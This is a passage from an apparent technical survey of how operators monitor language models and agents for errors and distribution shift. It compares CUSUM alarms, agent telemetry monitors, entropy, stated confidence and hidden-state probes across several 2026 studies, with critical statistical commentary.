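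Saeed and colleagues recommend running both the hidden-state CUSUM and the label histogram, since together they detect most of the changes. If their false alarms are independent, the pair would raise a false alarm in about 12% of unchanged streams for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. These rates are rough, because each comes from only 50 streams.

An alarm from the histogram would not necessarily mean lower quality. Saeed and colleagues say class-prior shift didn't reduce accuracy at either model size. That holds for the smaller model, but the larger one, before fine-tuning, scored 91.1% on normal data and 86.3% on the most unbalanced news. The 91.1% figure is an average over four tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the balance of topics.

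### The same signals on single decisions

SHIFT-JEV also uses its signals to decide when the model should decline to answer, but combining them helped less for this purpose. Risk scores with the format and consistency signals, risk scores without them, and the highest probability alone distinguished wrong decisions from correct ones about equally well. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.76 for the smaller model and 0.80 to 0.81 for the larger.

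Combining uncertainty measures produced a more reliable threshold. Saeed and colleagues aimed to keep errors below 10% of the answered questions, and ran 27 tests covering nine changed datasets and three training runs. The smaller model exceeded the target in 15 tests with a threshold on the highest probability, and in five with a combined uncertainty score. They suggest that the combined score did better because it takes the number of options into account. Adding the format and consistency signals raised the count to eight, but the tests share questions, so a difference of three means little.

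The hidden-state distance detected nearly every change of domain but was almost useless for finding wrong decisions, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. An unfamiliar question is not necessarily harder than a familiar-looking one. When Saeed and colleagues included the distance in the risk score, the results became less stable and exceeded the error targets more often.

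Using an alarm to switch to a stricter threshold worked better. On a set of exam questions, the share of streams with too many errors fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. In one case, on requests outside the listed options, the smaller model answered fewer questions after the alarm, but the share of streams above the error target rose from 20% to 38%.

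### Telemetry from software agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine or a calculator. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), each step produces a vector of measurements:

$$x_t=[e_t;\,u_t;\,m_t].$$

In the basic version, $e_t$ contains 32 numbers that summarise the text, and $u_t$ contains four statistics of token surprisal (the negative log-probability). $m_t$ contains seven measurements, including the kind of action, its duration, the output length and whether an error occurred. A small network with mostly fixed random weights learns from healthy runs to predict the next vector. Its prediction error on a new step measures how surprising that step is.

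Dubey keeps a separate CUSUM total for each of the three channels and raises an alarm based on the highest. If the monitor averaged all 43 numbers, the other 39 could dilute a change in the four surprisal statistics too much for it to be detected. In a simulation, keeping separate totals mattered more than the choice of network. A different network did better than Dubey's when it also used separate totals.

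The study covers 2,823 episodes, each a complete attempt at a task by an agent running on a small Qwen or Llama model or on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey writes in the introduction that 770 of the episodes used real tools, but in a later section that all of them did, so it is unclear how realistic the episodes are as a whole. Dubey deliberately introduced most of the failures and set the alarm threshold so that 5% of healthy validation episodes would exceed it. Detection varied greatly across nine datasets.

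| Failure | Share of episodes detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| A chain of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Drifting away from the goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Malformed tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor's advantage over a Mahalanobis distance computed on individual steps also depended on how long the episode continued after the failure began. The advantage was largest, at 40 percentage points, when the episode continued for at least nine steps, and was nine points when it continued for three or fewer.

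A monitor can rank failures well but still raise few useful alarms. On AFTraj-2K, a public collection that Dubey did not create, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745. At the 5% false-alarm setting, however, it detected only 4.8% of failures, no more than random alarms at that rate would. Of the failed episodes, 61% ended within three steps of the first mistake.

Combining two monitors also had mixed results. Of 1,002 episodes with introduced failures, the network-based monitor detected 645, the Mahalanobis monitor detected 429, and at least one of them detected 702. A logistic regression that combined their scores detected about 600, by Dubey's percentages, which is fewer than the network-based monitor detected alone. Its average AUROC over all datasets was higher than either monitor's, because each monitor did badly on some dataset. An operator who doesn't know which monitor suits a service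 might therefore prefer the combination, but one who has tested both should probably use the better one.

### Surprisal and tool results

Removing token surprisal from the agent monitor changed the AUROC by 0.000 and the detection rate by 0.002 on four datasets. An operator whose provider withholds log-probabilities could therefore use the monitor in this setting with almost no loss in performance. The monitor can detect loops and tool errors from the agent's actions, without a measure of the model's certainty, but surprisal may still be useful for detecting other failures.

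Measuring the content of tool results was much more useful. Dubey added nine such measurements, including whether a result was valid JSON and whether it resembled the agent's query. With these, detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58% of 313 episodes, and detection of behavioural failures such as loops rose from 74% to 79% of 561 episodes.

Those gains came from a version that gave the new measurements their own alarm, which can add detections but may also add false alarms. When the old and new measurements shared one false-alarm budget, detection of corrupted content rose only to 45%, and detection of behavioural failures fell by one point. Some of the new measurements also closely match the introduced faults. For example, a check for valid JSON will find malformed JSON but not a wrong price in a valid file.

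The monitor also depends heavily on its baseline. When calibrated on a Qwen agent, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy episodes from a Llama agent doing matched tasks, and its AUROC was 0.527. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent raised the AUROC to 0.885. If the model changed without notice and the operator kept using the old baseline, many alarms would show that something had changed, but the monitor could no longer distinguish failed episodes from healthy ones.

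### When another signal helps

For two standardised signals, the benefit of adding the second has an exact form. Suppose a failure shifts their means by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The squared Mahalanobis size of the shift, which determines how easily a joint test detects it, is

$$\lambda=\delta_1^2+\frac{(\delta_2-\rho\,\delta_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The first term is the first signal's contribution alone. The second signal adds to it only if it moves differently than its usual correlation with the first would predict.

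Suppose two signals have a correlation of 0.8 and a failure shifts the first by two standard deviations. A test on the first signal alone detects the failure 52% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the second signal shifts by 1.6 standard deviations, as the correlation predicts, $\lambda$ stays at 4 and the joint test detects the failure only 42% of the time, because its limit is higher. If the second signal doesn't shift at all, $\lambda$ rises to 11.1 and the detection rate to 86%. A signal that the failure doesn't affect can therefore still improve detection, because the joint test picks up the departure from the usual relation between the two signals.

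This is why adding another statistic from the same token probabilities often helps little, while adding a signal from a different source can help more. Dubey also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge agent episodes. Gemini detected all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases with corrupted context, while the telemetry monitor detected every corrupted-context case in the same dataset.

The largest gain came from checks that used knowledge of the task. One recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy episodes, while the telemetry monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. On 120 new episodes, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The calculation and the required calls must be known, so these checks would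 not work for a chatbot that gives general advice.

Failures that Dubey didn't introduce were harder for the telemetry monitor to detect. Of 30 ordinary episodes run at a high temperature, 11 failed, seven because the agent stopped without an answer. A five-line check for a missing final answer found all seven. The telemetry monitor found only one of three invented figures, and its AUROC over all the failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing. An agent that uses a wrong number from a tool would pass all these checks if the number were in the correct format. Detecting that error, like detecting the changed tax rate, requires outside information.

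## Errors visible in hidden states but not in confidence

When an agent copies a wrong number from a tool, everything its operator logs can look normal, including the model's confidence. The model's hidden states might still differ from those in a correct run. Several 2026 preprints tested this, mostly on open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

The results bear on three separate claims about a property. The property is readable if a probe can recover it from hidden states. It adds information beyond confidence scores if the probe improves on predictions made from those scores alone. It predicts failure if replies with a high probe score are wrong more often.

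Suppose a probe on hidden states can tell French questions from English ones almost perfectly, while the model's confidence is the same for both. If the model also answers both languages equally well, the probe doesn't help find wrong answers.

### Flat entropy and falling accuracy

One reason to use hidden states is evidence that confidence can miss errors. Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, compared mean token entropy with accuracy on tasks of increasing difficulty. In the larger of two experiments, GPT-4o-mini received 1,000 mathematics problems at each of three difficulty levels.

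| Problems | Mean entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.172 | 95.0% |
| MATH, level 3 | 0.167 | 81.9% |
| MATH, level 5 | 0.186 | 61.8% |

Accuracy fell by 33 points from the easiest problems to the hardest, while mean entropy changed by 0.019. An operator monitoring mean entropy would hardly have noticed a switch from one to the other.

The other experiment used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and six physics questions per difficulty category. The largest model's accuracy fell from 100% in the easiest category to 17% in the hardest, while its entropy rose from 0.091 to 0.102. Six questions per category are too few to establish that entropy is flat across categories. For the smallest model, only a difference of about 0.1 or more between two categories would have been significant, which is nearly a third of its average entropy.

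Gamal Eldin concludes that entropy can't help identify unreliable answers. That doesn't follow, because the experiments compare averages over categories and never compare right answers with wrong ones within a category. Suppose mean entropy is 0.165 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones on the arithmetic problems, and 0.13 and 0.277 on the level 5 problems. The category averages are then 0.172 and 0.186, as in the table, yet entropy is much higher for wrong answers in both categories.

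A theorem in the same preprint has a similar gap. Its premise is that entropy depends only on the weights, the temperature and the context. The context includes the question, so an unfamiliar question can change the entropy, and the premise doesn't support the theorem's conclusion that entropy can't depend on how unfamiliar the task is.

The choice of statistic may also explain part of the result. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that the mean entropy of one model's replies to MATH problems barely separated right answers from wrong ones, while the summed entropy separated them well. If GPT-4o-mini wrote longer solutions to harder problems, its summed entropy would have risen even though the mean stayed flat.

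Entropy did carry information in Mason and Anand (2026), *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They asked four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 200 questions, half with known answers and half designed to make the model invent something, such as a question about a nonexistent disease. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. When an operator could check 10% of the replies, choosing them by entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.7%. Checking a random 10% would have raised it by only about 2.4 points.

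The signal reversed for citations, where the models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones. A plausible author and year are easy to generate, but a real reference requires specific details. Entropy therefore helps detect some errors but is misleading for others, and averaging it over outputs of different kinds can hide both effects.

### Stated confidence at the first mistake

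Confidence stated in words did worse in Mason and Anand's experiment, where it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones (AUROC 0.28 to 0.36).

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, looked for where a solution goes wrong. Four open models solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they gave one percentage for the chance that the step was correct and another for the chance that everything so far was correct. Theron kept problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, then used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step. The resulting dataset had 2,017 solutions with an error.

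| Model | Solutions with an error | Confidence so far, at first wrong step | Average in error-free solutions | Confidence fell by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 489 | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 701 | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 761 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 66 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

(The last column leaves out solutions that went wrong at the first step, since they have no earlier percentage to fall from.)

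To measure discrimination, Theron labelled every step from the first mistake onwards as off track. Late steps are therefore off track more often than early ones, so the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. Comparing only steps with the same number removes the effect of step number, and stated confidence then had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561, close to guessing.

A monitor that averaged over thousands of steps might still detect Llama's two-point gap between flawed and sound solutions, but the gap is too small for deciding whether to trust a particular step.

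The models did respond to doubt when someone else inserted it. Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, inserted a confidence level of 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often with 10% than with 95%. After a correct step, however, inserting 10% lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 18.1 points.

Inserting doubt after an alarm therefore pays only if enough alarms are true. If it gains $g$ points after a wrong step and loses $l$ after a correct one, the share of true alarms has to exceed

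$$\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

For Llama, $g$ was 10.2 and $l$ was 13.0, so at least 56% of alarms would have to be true, compared with at least 36% for Qwen. The models' own percentages hardly ever fell, so they couldn't have served as such an alarm.

Claude found the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions from a test set labelled by people, and agreed with Theron on 28 of 30 solutions from the experiment. Moving the marked error one step either way left the confidence figures almost unchanged, so Claude's mistakes as judge are unlikely to explain the result. The bigger limitation is that Theron tested only stated percentages. Token probabilities may have changed at the same steps, as might the confidence of larger models or models trained to reason at length.

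### Removing confidence from a probe's score

A probe that predicts errors from hidden states may be detecting little more than confidence, even where a confidence score misses errors. The model computes its output probabilities from the final hidden state, and earlier hidden states already contain much of the same information. A probe can therefore score well by reconstructing the confidence that the operator could have read directly.

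Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how much of a linear probe's ability to predict token loss from a hidden state remains after controlling for the maximum token probability and the activation norm, which is the length of the hidden-state vector. Carmichael ran the models on Wikipedia articles. The token loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

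The measure is a partial rank correlation. It replaces the probe scores, losses and controls with their ranks, then fits a linear regression to predict the ranks of the probe scores from those of the controls, and another to do the same for the losses. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. With a single control $c$, a probe score $s$ and a loss $\ell$, it equals

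$$\rho_{s\ell\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{s\ell}-\rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}.$$

Two probes can correlate equally well with loss but differ in how much information they add to confidence. Suppose both probes have a correlation of 0.55 with loss, and confidence has a correlation of −0.7 with loss. If the first probe's correlation with confidence is also −0.7, their shared relation with confidence alone would produce a correlation of 0.49 between the probe and loss, and the partial correlation controlling for confidence is only 0.12. If the second probe's correlation with confidence is −0.4, its partial correlation is 0.41, so it would give the operator much more information beyond confidence.

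Carmichael also trained the probe with this aim. A regression first predicted each token's loss from the two controls, and the probe learned to tell whether the actual loss was higher or lower than predicted.

Across 13 models from six families, the two controls accounted for an average of 57.7% of the raw correlation. The share was between 49% and 76% for every model except Gemma 3 1B, where it was 21%. That exception is weak evidence about errors, because even a probe with random weights had a partial correlation of 0.213 on that model.

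How much remains depends on which confidence readings the operator already has. The table shows the effect of adding controls one at a time.

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Maximum probability | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Maximum probability and norm | 0.282 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Maximum probability, norm and entropy | 0.196 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

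Carmichael's standard controls do not include entropy, though an operator with access to hidden states can compute it with very little extra work. Adding it reduces Qwen's remainder from 0.240 to 0.103. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as too weak to count, so Qwen exceeds the threshold only if the operator knows the maximum probability but not the entropy.

Carmichael ran a stricter test of whether the probe had information that the output lacks altogether, training a small network to predict loss from the last layer's hidden state and using its prediction as an extra control. On Qwen2.5 7B, a remainder of about 0.13 survived, and making the network eight times as wide made no difference. However, entropy alone had reduced the remainder further, to 0.103. The last hidden state determines the entropy, so a network that extracted everything useful from that state should have removed at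 least as much. The network evidently missed some useful information, so 0.13 probably overestimates what the output doesn't reveal.

### Models without a usable remainder

On some models, almost no correlation remained after the standard controls. The partial correlation was 0.286 for Llama 3.2 1B but 0.091 for the 3B version and 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was between 0.21 and 0.28 for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

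The best comparison uses Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text with similar methods. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads (units that combine information from different tokens), and both had a partial correlation of about 0.105. A version of the 1.4B model trained on text with duplicates removed had 0.100. The six other sizes ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. Probing a different layer or using a nonlinear probe did not raise the low models to the level of the others.

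Carmichael attributes the loss to the combination of layers and heads. Evidence from outside Pythia complicates this explanation, because Mistral 7B has the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size as Llama 3.1 8B, yet its partial correlation was 0.313. Within Pythia, a random choice of two sizes out of eight would give such a large gap one time in 28 ($p=0.036$), which is the smallest p-value the statistical test can produce. The test also assumes that the pair was chosen in advance.

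Measurements during training suggest that the signal also depends on when training stops. The 1.4B Pythia model had a partial correlation of 0.314 early on, 0.113 after 32,000 training steps, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. If its developers had stopped at 64,000 steps, it would have counted as having a usable signal. Operators therefore can't tell from a model's specifications whether a probe will add anything, and need to measure it on the exact version they deploy.

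### Errors that only the probe finds

An operator can't tell from a partial correlation of 0.25 how many more errors a probe would find. To estimate this, Carmichael flagged the 20% of tokens with the lowest confidence and, separately, the 20% with the highest probe scores. An error here means a token with above-median loss, so half of all tokens count as errors, including many unusual but correct words.

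On GPT-2, 14.4% of the errors were flagged by the probe but not by confidence. A random score would have flagged 13.0% that confidence missed, because confidence misses roughly 65% of the errors and flagging 20% of tokens at random catches a fifth of those. The probe therefore improved on chance by 1.4 percentage points.

The same calculation applies to questions with right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5 7B answered 40% of the medical licensing questions in MedQA wrongly, and the probe alone flagged 13.4% of the wrong answers. If confidence had flagged only wrong answers, it would have caught half of them, and random flags would have caught another 10% of them. If confidence had been no better than chance, random flags would have caught another 16%. The probe's 13.4% lies between these figures, so it is weak evidence that the probe did better than random flagging.

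A high partial correlation on Wikipedia didn't guarantee that a probe would catch errors on MedQA. Phi-3 Mini's was 0.300, one of the highest, but its probe alone flagged only 4.1% of the wrong MedQA answers.

If each method flags 20% of the replies, reviewers may also have to read up to 40% of them. A fair comparison would be with a looser confidence threshold that flags the same number of replies, and Carmichael found that confidence was the more precise of the two signals at every flag rate.

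The probe was least useful for confident falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, its AUROC on confidently wrong answers was between 0.499 and 0.568 for three models. This fits Carmichael's use of token loss to train the probe. Token loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, and a model that has learned a misconception predicts its usual wording very well.

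### Detecting a wrong number in the context

Carmichael tested whether probes added information to confidence scores on ordinary text. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied an artificial task where a probe of the hidden states detected errors almost perfectly, while confidence was almost useless for detecting them.

Goel and colleagues generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and placed a wrong answer in the record of an earlier step. For example, if a shop has 12 boxes of 5 pens, the clean record gives 60 pens and the corrupted one 61, and the model then has to work out what the pens cost at £2 each. They also corrupted answers by multiplying them by ten, using the wrong operation or unit, or confusing a percentage with its remainder.

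The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 4B, the last both with and without extended reasoning. A logistic regression on the hidden states learned to tell corrupted records from clean ones. For comparison, Goel and colleagues computed six signals from the output probabilities:

- the highest entropy at any token
- the mean entropy
- the mean entropy over the first 20 tokens
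- the lowest maximum probability at any token
- the mean gap between the two most likely tokens
- the mean negative log-probability

| Model | Probe detects corruption | Best output signal | Same probe predicts failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

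(All values are AUROCs, and the probe reads the last token of the prompt.)

Corruption was thus readable from the hidden states, but the output signals detected it poorly. The models' wording was no better at revealing it. Without extended reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 replies. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models gave values near 0 or near 1, but the low-scoring replies were wrong about as often as the high-scoring ones.

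The comparison may somewhat understate how well the output signals perform. The highest entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on both Llama models, for detection and for failure. A constant value would produce the same result, so the software may have recorded the entropy incorrectly. With extended reasoning, the same signal had an AUROC of 0.308 for detection, which an operator with labelled examples could raise to 0.69 by reversing the signal.

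### Clues in the text itself

Goel and colleagues interpret the probe's success as evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't express. Their controls rule out some simpler explanations. When they tested the probe on problems absent from its training data, its AUROC changed by at most 0.003. When they trained it on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC was always above 0.91.

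Another result from Goel and colleagues points to a simpler explanation that is still possible. Averaging over all tokens in Qwen2.5 3B gave an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, which only looks up a fixed vector for each token. The average at that layer therefore reflects little more than which tokens the prompt contains. Their suggested explanation, that later tokens have already processed the corruption, cannot apply at layer 0 because no processing has happened yet.

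The corrupted text must therefore contain clues. Multiplying by ten adds a digit, and a wrong unit changes a word. Even adding one might be detectable if the problem generator tends to produce round numbers. Deeper layers raise the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.99 and may well check some of the arithmetic, but most of the separation is possible without such checks. A classifier given only the prompt text would show how much the hidden states add, just as a control for maximum probability does in Carmichael's work. For arithmetic, software could also repeat the calculation and find every wrong number.

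### From detecting corruption to predicting wrong answers

The last column of the table matters more for monitoring. It shows that, among corrupted records, the probe's score did not predict which would lead to a wrong final answer.

This is understandable because the probe was trained on examples labeled clean or corrupted, so it learned to give every corrupted record a high score. Suppose ten corrupted records all score between 0.97 and 0.99, and the model recovers from four of them by recalculating the earlier step. The scores separate all ten from clean records, but there is no reason to expect the small differences among them to match which four the model recovers from.

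Goel and colleagues report that their experiment refuted a hypothesis they had registered beforehand, "persistence beats peak". The hypothesis was that the share of steps on which the probe exceeded its threshold would predict failure better than the highest score at any step. This was plausible, since a brief disturbance might do no harm while a lasting one spoils the answer. Neither measure separated failures from recoveries in any model. The probe exceeded its threshold on 96% to 100% of corrupted records, so the highest score in particular had little room to vary.

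The experiment was too small to show that the probe contains no information about failure. A failure here is a case where the model answered correctly with the clean record but wrongly with the corrupted one. For Qwen3 4B without extended reasoning, accuracy was 29.1% on clean records and 27.9% on corrupted ones, which fits 25 and 24 correct answers out of 86, so at most 25 cases could count as failures.

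The interpretation of the AUROC of 0.47 depends on the comparison group, which the paper defines in two ways. One definition counts every other corrupted record as a non-failure. Most of that group would also have wrong final answers, because the model couldn't solve those problems even with a clean record. The other compares failures only with recoveries, which leaves at most 25 problems for this model, so chance could move the AUROC by more than 0.2 in either direction.

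The small effect of the corruption is puzzling. A model that continues from 61 pens should usually get the wrong price, yet Qwen3 4B lost a net total of only one correct answer. Goel and colleagues say the models generally fell by 4 to 8 points, which doesn't match the 1.2 points they report for Qwen3 4B. Extended reasoning lowered accuracy on corrupted records to 1.2%, but those replies averaged only 90 tokens, which is very short for a worked solution. They may have hit a length limit, as Leong's reasoning judges did.

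Goel and colleagues also tried acting on the probe's alarms. They had Qwen2.5 3B regenerate the suspect step in 65 corrupted records, which corrected 21 final answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. A different method sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest probe score, which corrected four answers and made one wrong. Both results suggest some benefit, but neither is large enough to show that removing the detected state reliably removes the error.

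Hidden states may still predict wrong answers. A probe can learn from labels for failure instead of corruption, as the network in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* did. To justify the extra access and labelling, such a probe would have to outperform the output probabilities, including their entropy, on the same replies and find more wrong answers for the same number of checks.

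## Whether monitors built on hidden states survive a shift

A probe that detects wrong answers may stop detecting them when users ask new kinds of questions, because it learned from labelled replies to the old ones. Operators need the probe most at that point, since nobody has labelled the new replies yet. Tsatsos and Duan tested how changes to the model affect probes. Other researchers have changed the inputs instead, and their results range from almost no loss in performance to complete failure.

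### A model that judges its own code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared hidden states with confidence on two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered Yes or No when asked whether each program was correct. The balanced accuracy of these verdicts, which averages the share of correct programs accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected, was only 57% to 74%. An operator who knew which verdicts to trust could run resource-intensive tests only on the other programs.

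Confidence here is the probability the model assigned to its own verdict. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, trained on 512 correct and 512 incorrect verdicts.

Campos and colleagues also tried to find the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. Earlier work on ordinary questions had suggested that a predictor based on such a part holds up better when the data change. The method takes the hidden states of two programs, $h_b$ and $h_s$, and copies part of the second into the first:

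$$h'=h_b+RR^\top(h_s-h_b).$$

The matrix $R$ defines a six-dimensional subspace, and $RR^\top$ keeps only the part of a vector in that subspace. For example, if a hidden state had three numbers and the subspace covered only the first, copying from (−3, 4, 0) into (2, 5, 1) would give (−3, 5, 1). The model continues its computation from the altered state, and training adjusts $R$ until the model outputs the second program's verdict for the first program.

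An operator can use the subspace in two ways. A value probe, a logistic regression on the six coordinates, estimates the probability that they represent a Yes. The further this probability is from one half, the more the operator trusts the verdict. Counterfactual simulation copies a program's coordinates into 16 other programs and measures how consistently the model repeats the verdict, which takes 16 extra runs.

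The table shows how well each method separated right verdicts from wrong ones. LiveCodeBench (L) contains algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench (B) contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The language tests used LiveCodeBench problems, with programs in Python, C++ or Java.

| Model and method | L | L to B | B | B to L | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
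| Qwen, probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen, counterfactual simulation | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.759 | 0.728 |
| Qwen, value probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.579 | 0.695 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.544 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.779 | 0.572 | 0.601 | 0.556 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
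| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

(All values are AUROCs, and "L to B" means trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench.)

For familiar data from LiveCodeBench and the language sets, the hidden-state methods scored 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for confidence. This lead shrank when the programming language was new. The value probe on Qwen held up best, beating the best method without a causal subspace by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

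Performance dropped more when the benchmark changed. When Campos and colleagues trained the Qwen methods on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, all three fell to between 0.453 and 0.485, below confidence at 0.552. An operator who had replaced confidence with any of these methods would have had a worse monitor and could not have known it without labels.

Part of that fall occurred because verdicts on BigCodeBench are hard to assess. Even a value probe trained on BigCodeBench scored only 0.579. Of the 0.255 that the value probe lost, about 0.16 reflects the harder benchmark and 0.09 the mismatch in training data. For the ordinary probe, the mismatch accounts for more of the loss, about 0.16 compared with 0.06 for the harder benchmark.

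The causal methods did much better when trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench than in the reverse direction. They scored 0.68 and 0.70, about level with confidence.

### What the code probes may have learned

The published acceptance rates suggest a simple explanation for some of these results. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of gpt-oss's programs passed the tests, but the model accepted only 45% of them. Together with its balanced accuracy, these rates imply that a Yes was right about 89% of the time and a No only about 27%. An operator could therefore do well by trusting every Yes and distrusting every No. For a score with only two values,

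$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl[P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{right})-P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{wrong})\bigr].$$

With the LiveCodeBench rates, the rule would score ½ + ½(0.73 − 0.10), or about 0.81, close to the probe's 0.829. On BigCodeBench, a Yes was slightly less reliable than a No, and the same rule would score about 0.47, close to the transferred probe's 0.478. The probe may have learned little more than which answer the model was about to give. Confidence can't benefit from this rule because it doesn't depend on whether the verdict was Yes or No.

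Qwen's probe shows a similar pattern when trained on BigCodeBench, where No verdicts were more reliable than Yes verdicts. Trusting every No would score about 0.62 there and 0.49 on LiveCodeBench, close to the probe's 0.639 and 0.516. The causal methods measure how clear a verdict is, whether it is Yes or No, so they can't learn such a rule as easily. This may be why they transferred better from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench.

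(These calculations use rates from the first of three test partitions, so they are approximate.)

The rule also accounts for much of gpt-oss's lead in new languages. Trusting every Yes would score about 0.70 on average, while the trained methods scored 0.65 to 0.69. For Qwen, the best such rule reaches only about 0.62, well below the causal methods' 0.728, so the subspace seems to contain information beyond what the rule uses. When Campos and colleagues used random six-dimensional subspaces instead, the score in new languages fell from between 0.70 and 0.75 to between 0.48 and 0.61, so the improvement doesn't come merely from using fewer dimensions.

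A subspace that controls the verdict doesn't necessarily indicate whether the verdict is right. In some of gpt-oss's layers, copying the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but value probes on those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages.

Much of what the methods detected was how difficult the problem was, rather than a fault in a particular program. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the trained Qwen methods scored about 0.62 in new languages. The team also trained probes to predict whether the program itself was correct. On familiar languages, a probe on Qwen's hidden state before Qwen had written any code scored 0.891, compared with 0.886 for one that had the finished program. Such a probe can help an operator decide which problems need testing, but not which of several attempts at the same problem to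 keep.

Predictions of program correctness transferred better between benchmarks than predictions about the verdict. However, confidence, which needs no labels, came within 0.01 of the best trained method in every transfer.

### Predictions from the question alone

A predictor that depends on the difficulty of familiar problems is likely to fail when the problems change. Nguyen's comparison of small models, mentioned earlier, is a clear case. The supervised predictors in that study used an embedding of the user's question, a vector representing its text, and one version also used how closely the question matched entries in a knowledge base. None of them used hidden states or the model's reply.

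The classifiers learned from 1,000 labelled questions which regions of this space contained easy questions. One trained on Qwen's successes and failures worked about as well for Llama and Mistral, which suggests it had learned what makes a question hard in general. But on TriviaQA, the classifiers did little better than guessing for any of the three models, while the mean log-probability of the reply still worked well.

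Nguyen also claims that a classifier trained on 1,000 examples never beats log-probability, but the paper's results contradict this. On familiar questions, one classifier scored 0.662 for Llama, while log-probability scored 0.650. With 100 training examples, the classifier reached 0.692 for the same model. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so it is fairer to say that the two methods tie on familiar questions. The drop on TriviaQA is much larger than any of these differences.

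Hidden states contain information about both the question and the reply, and a probe may learn to rely on either, so this collapse isn't evidence against hidden states themselves.

Some probes keep their lead over the model's own confidence after a shift. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested one on an artificial task in which a model must recall which obligation in a text belongs to which entity. After training, the probe stayed fixed while the test changed to unfamiliar names and obligations, new distracting text or a different amount of interfering information. It outperformed confidence on all six models under each change, by 0.100 on average. When two changes occurred together, it was still ahead on five of the six. The underlying task stayed the same in all of these tests, as it did when Campos and colleagues changed the programming language but kept the problems.

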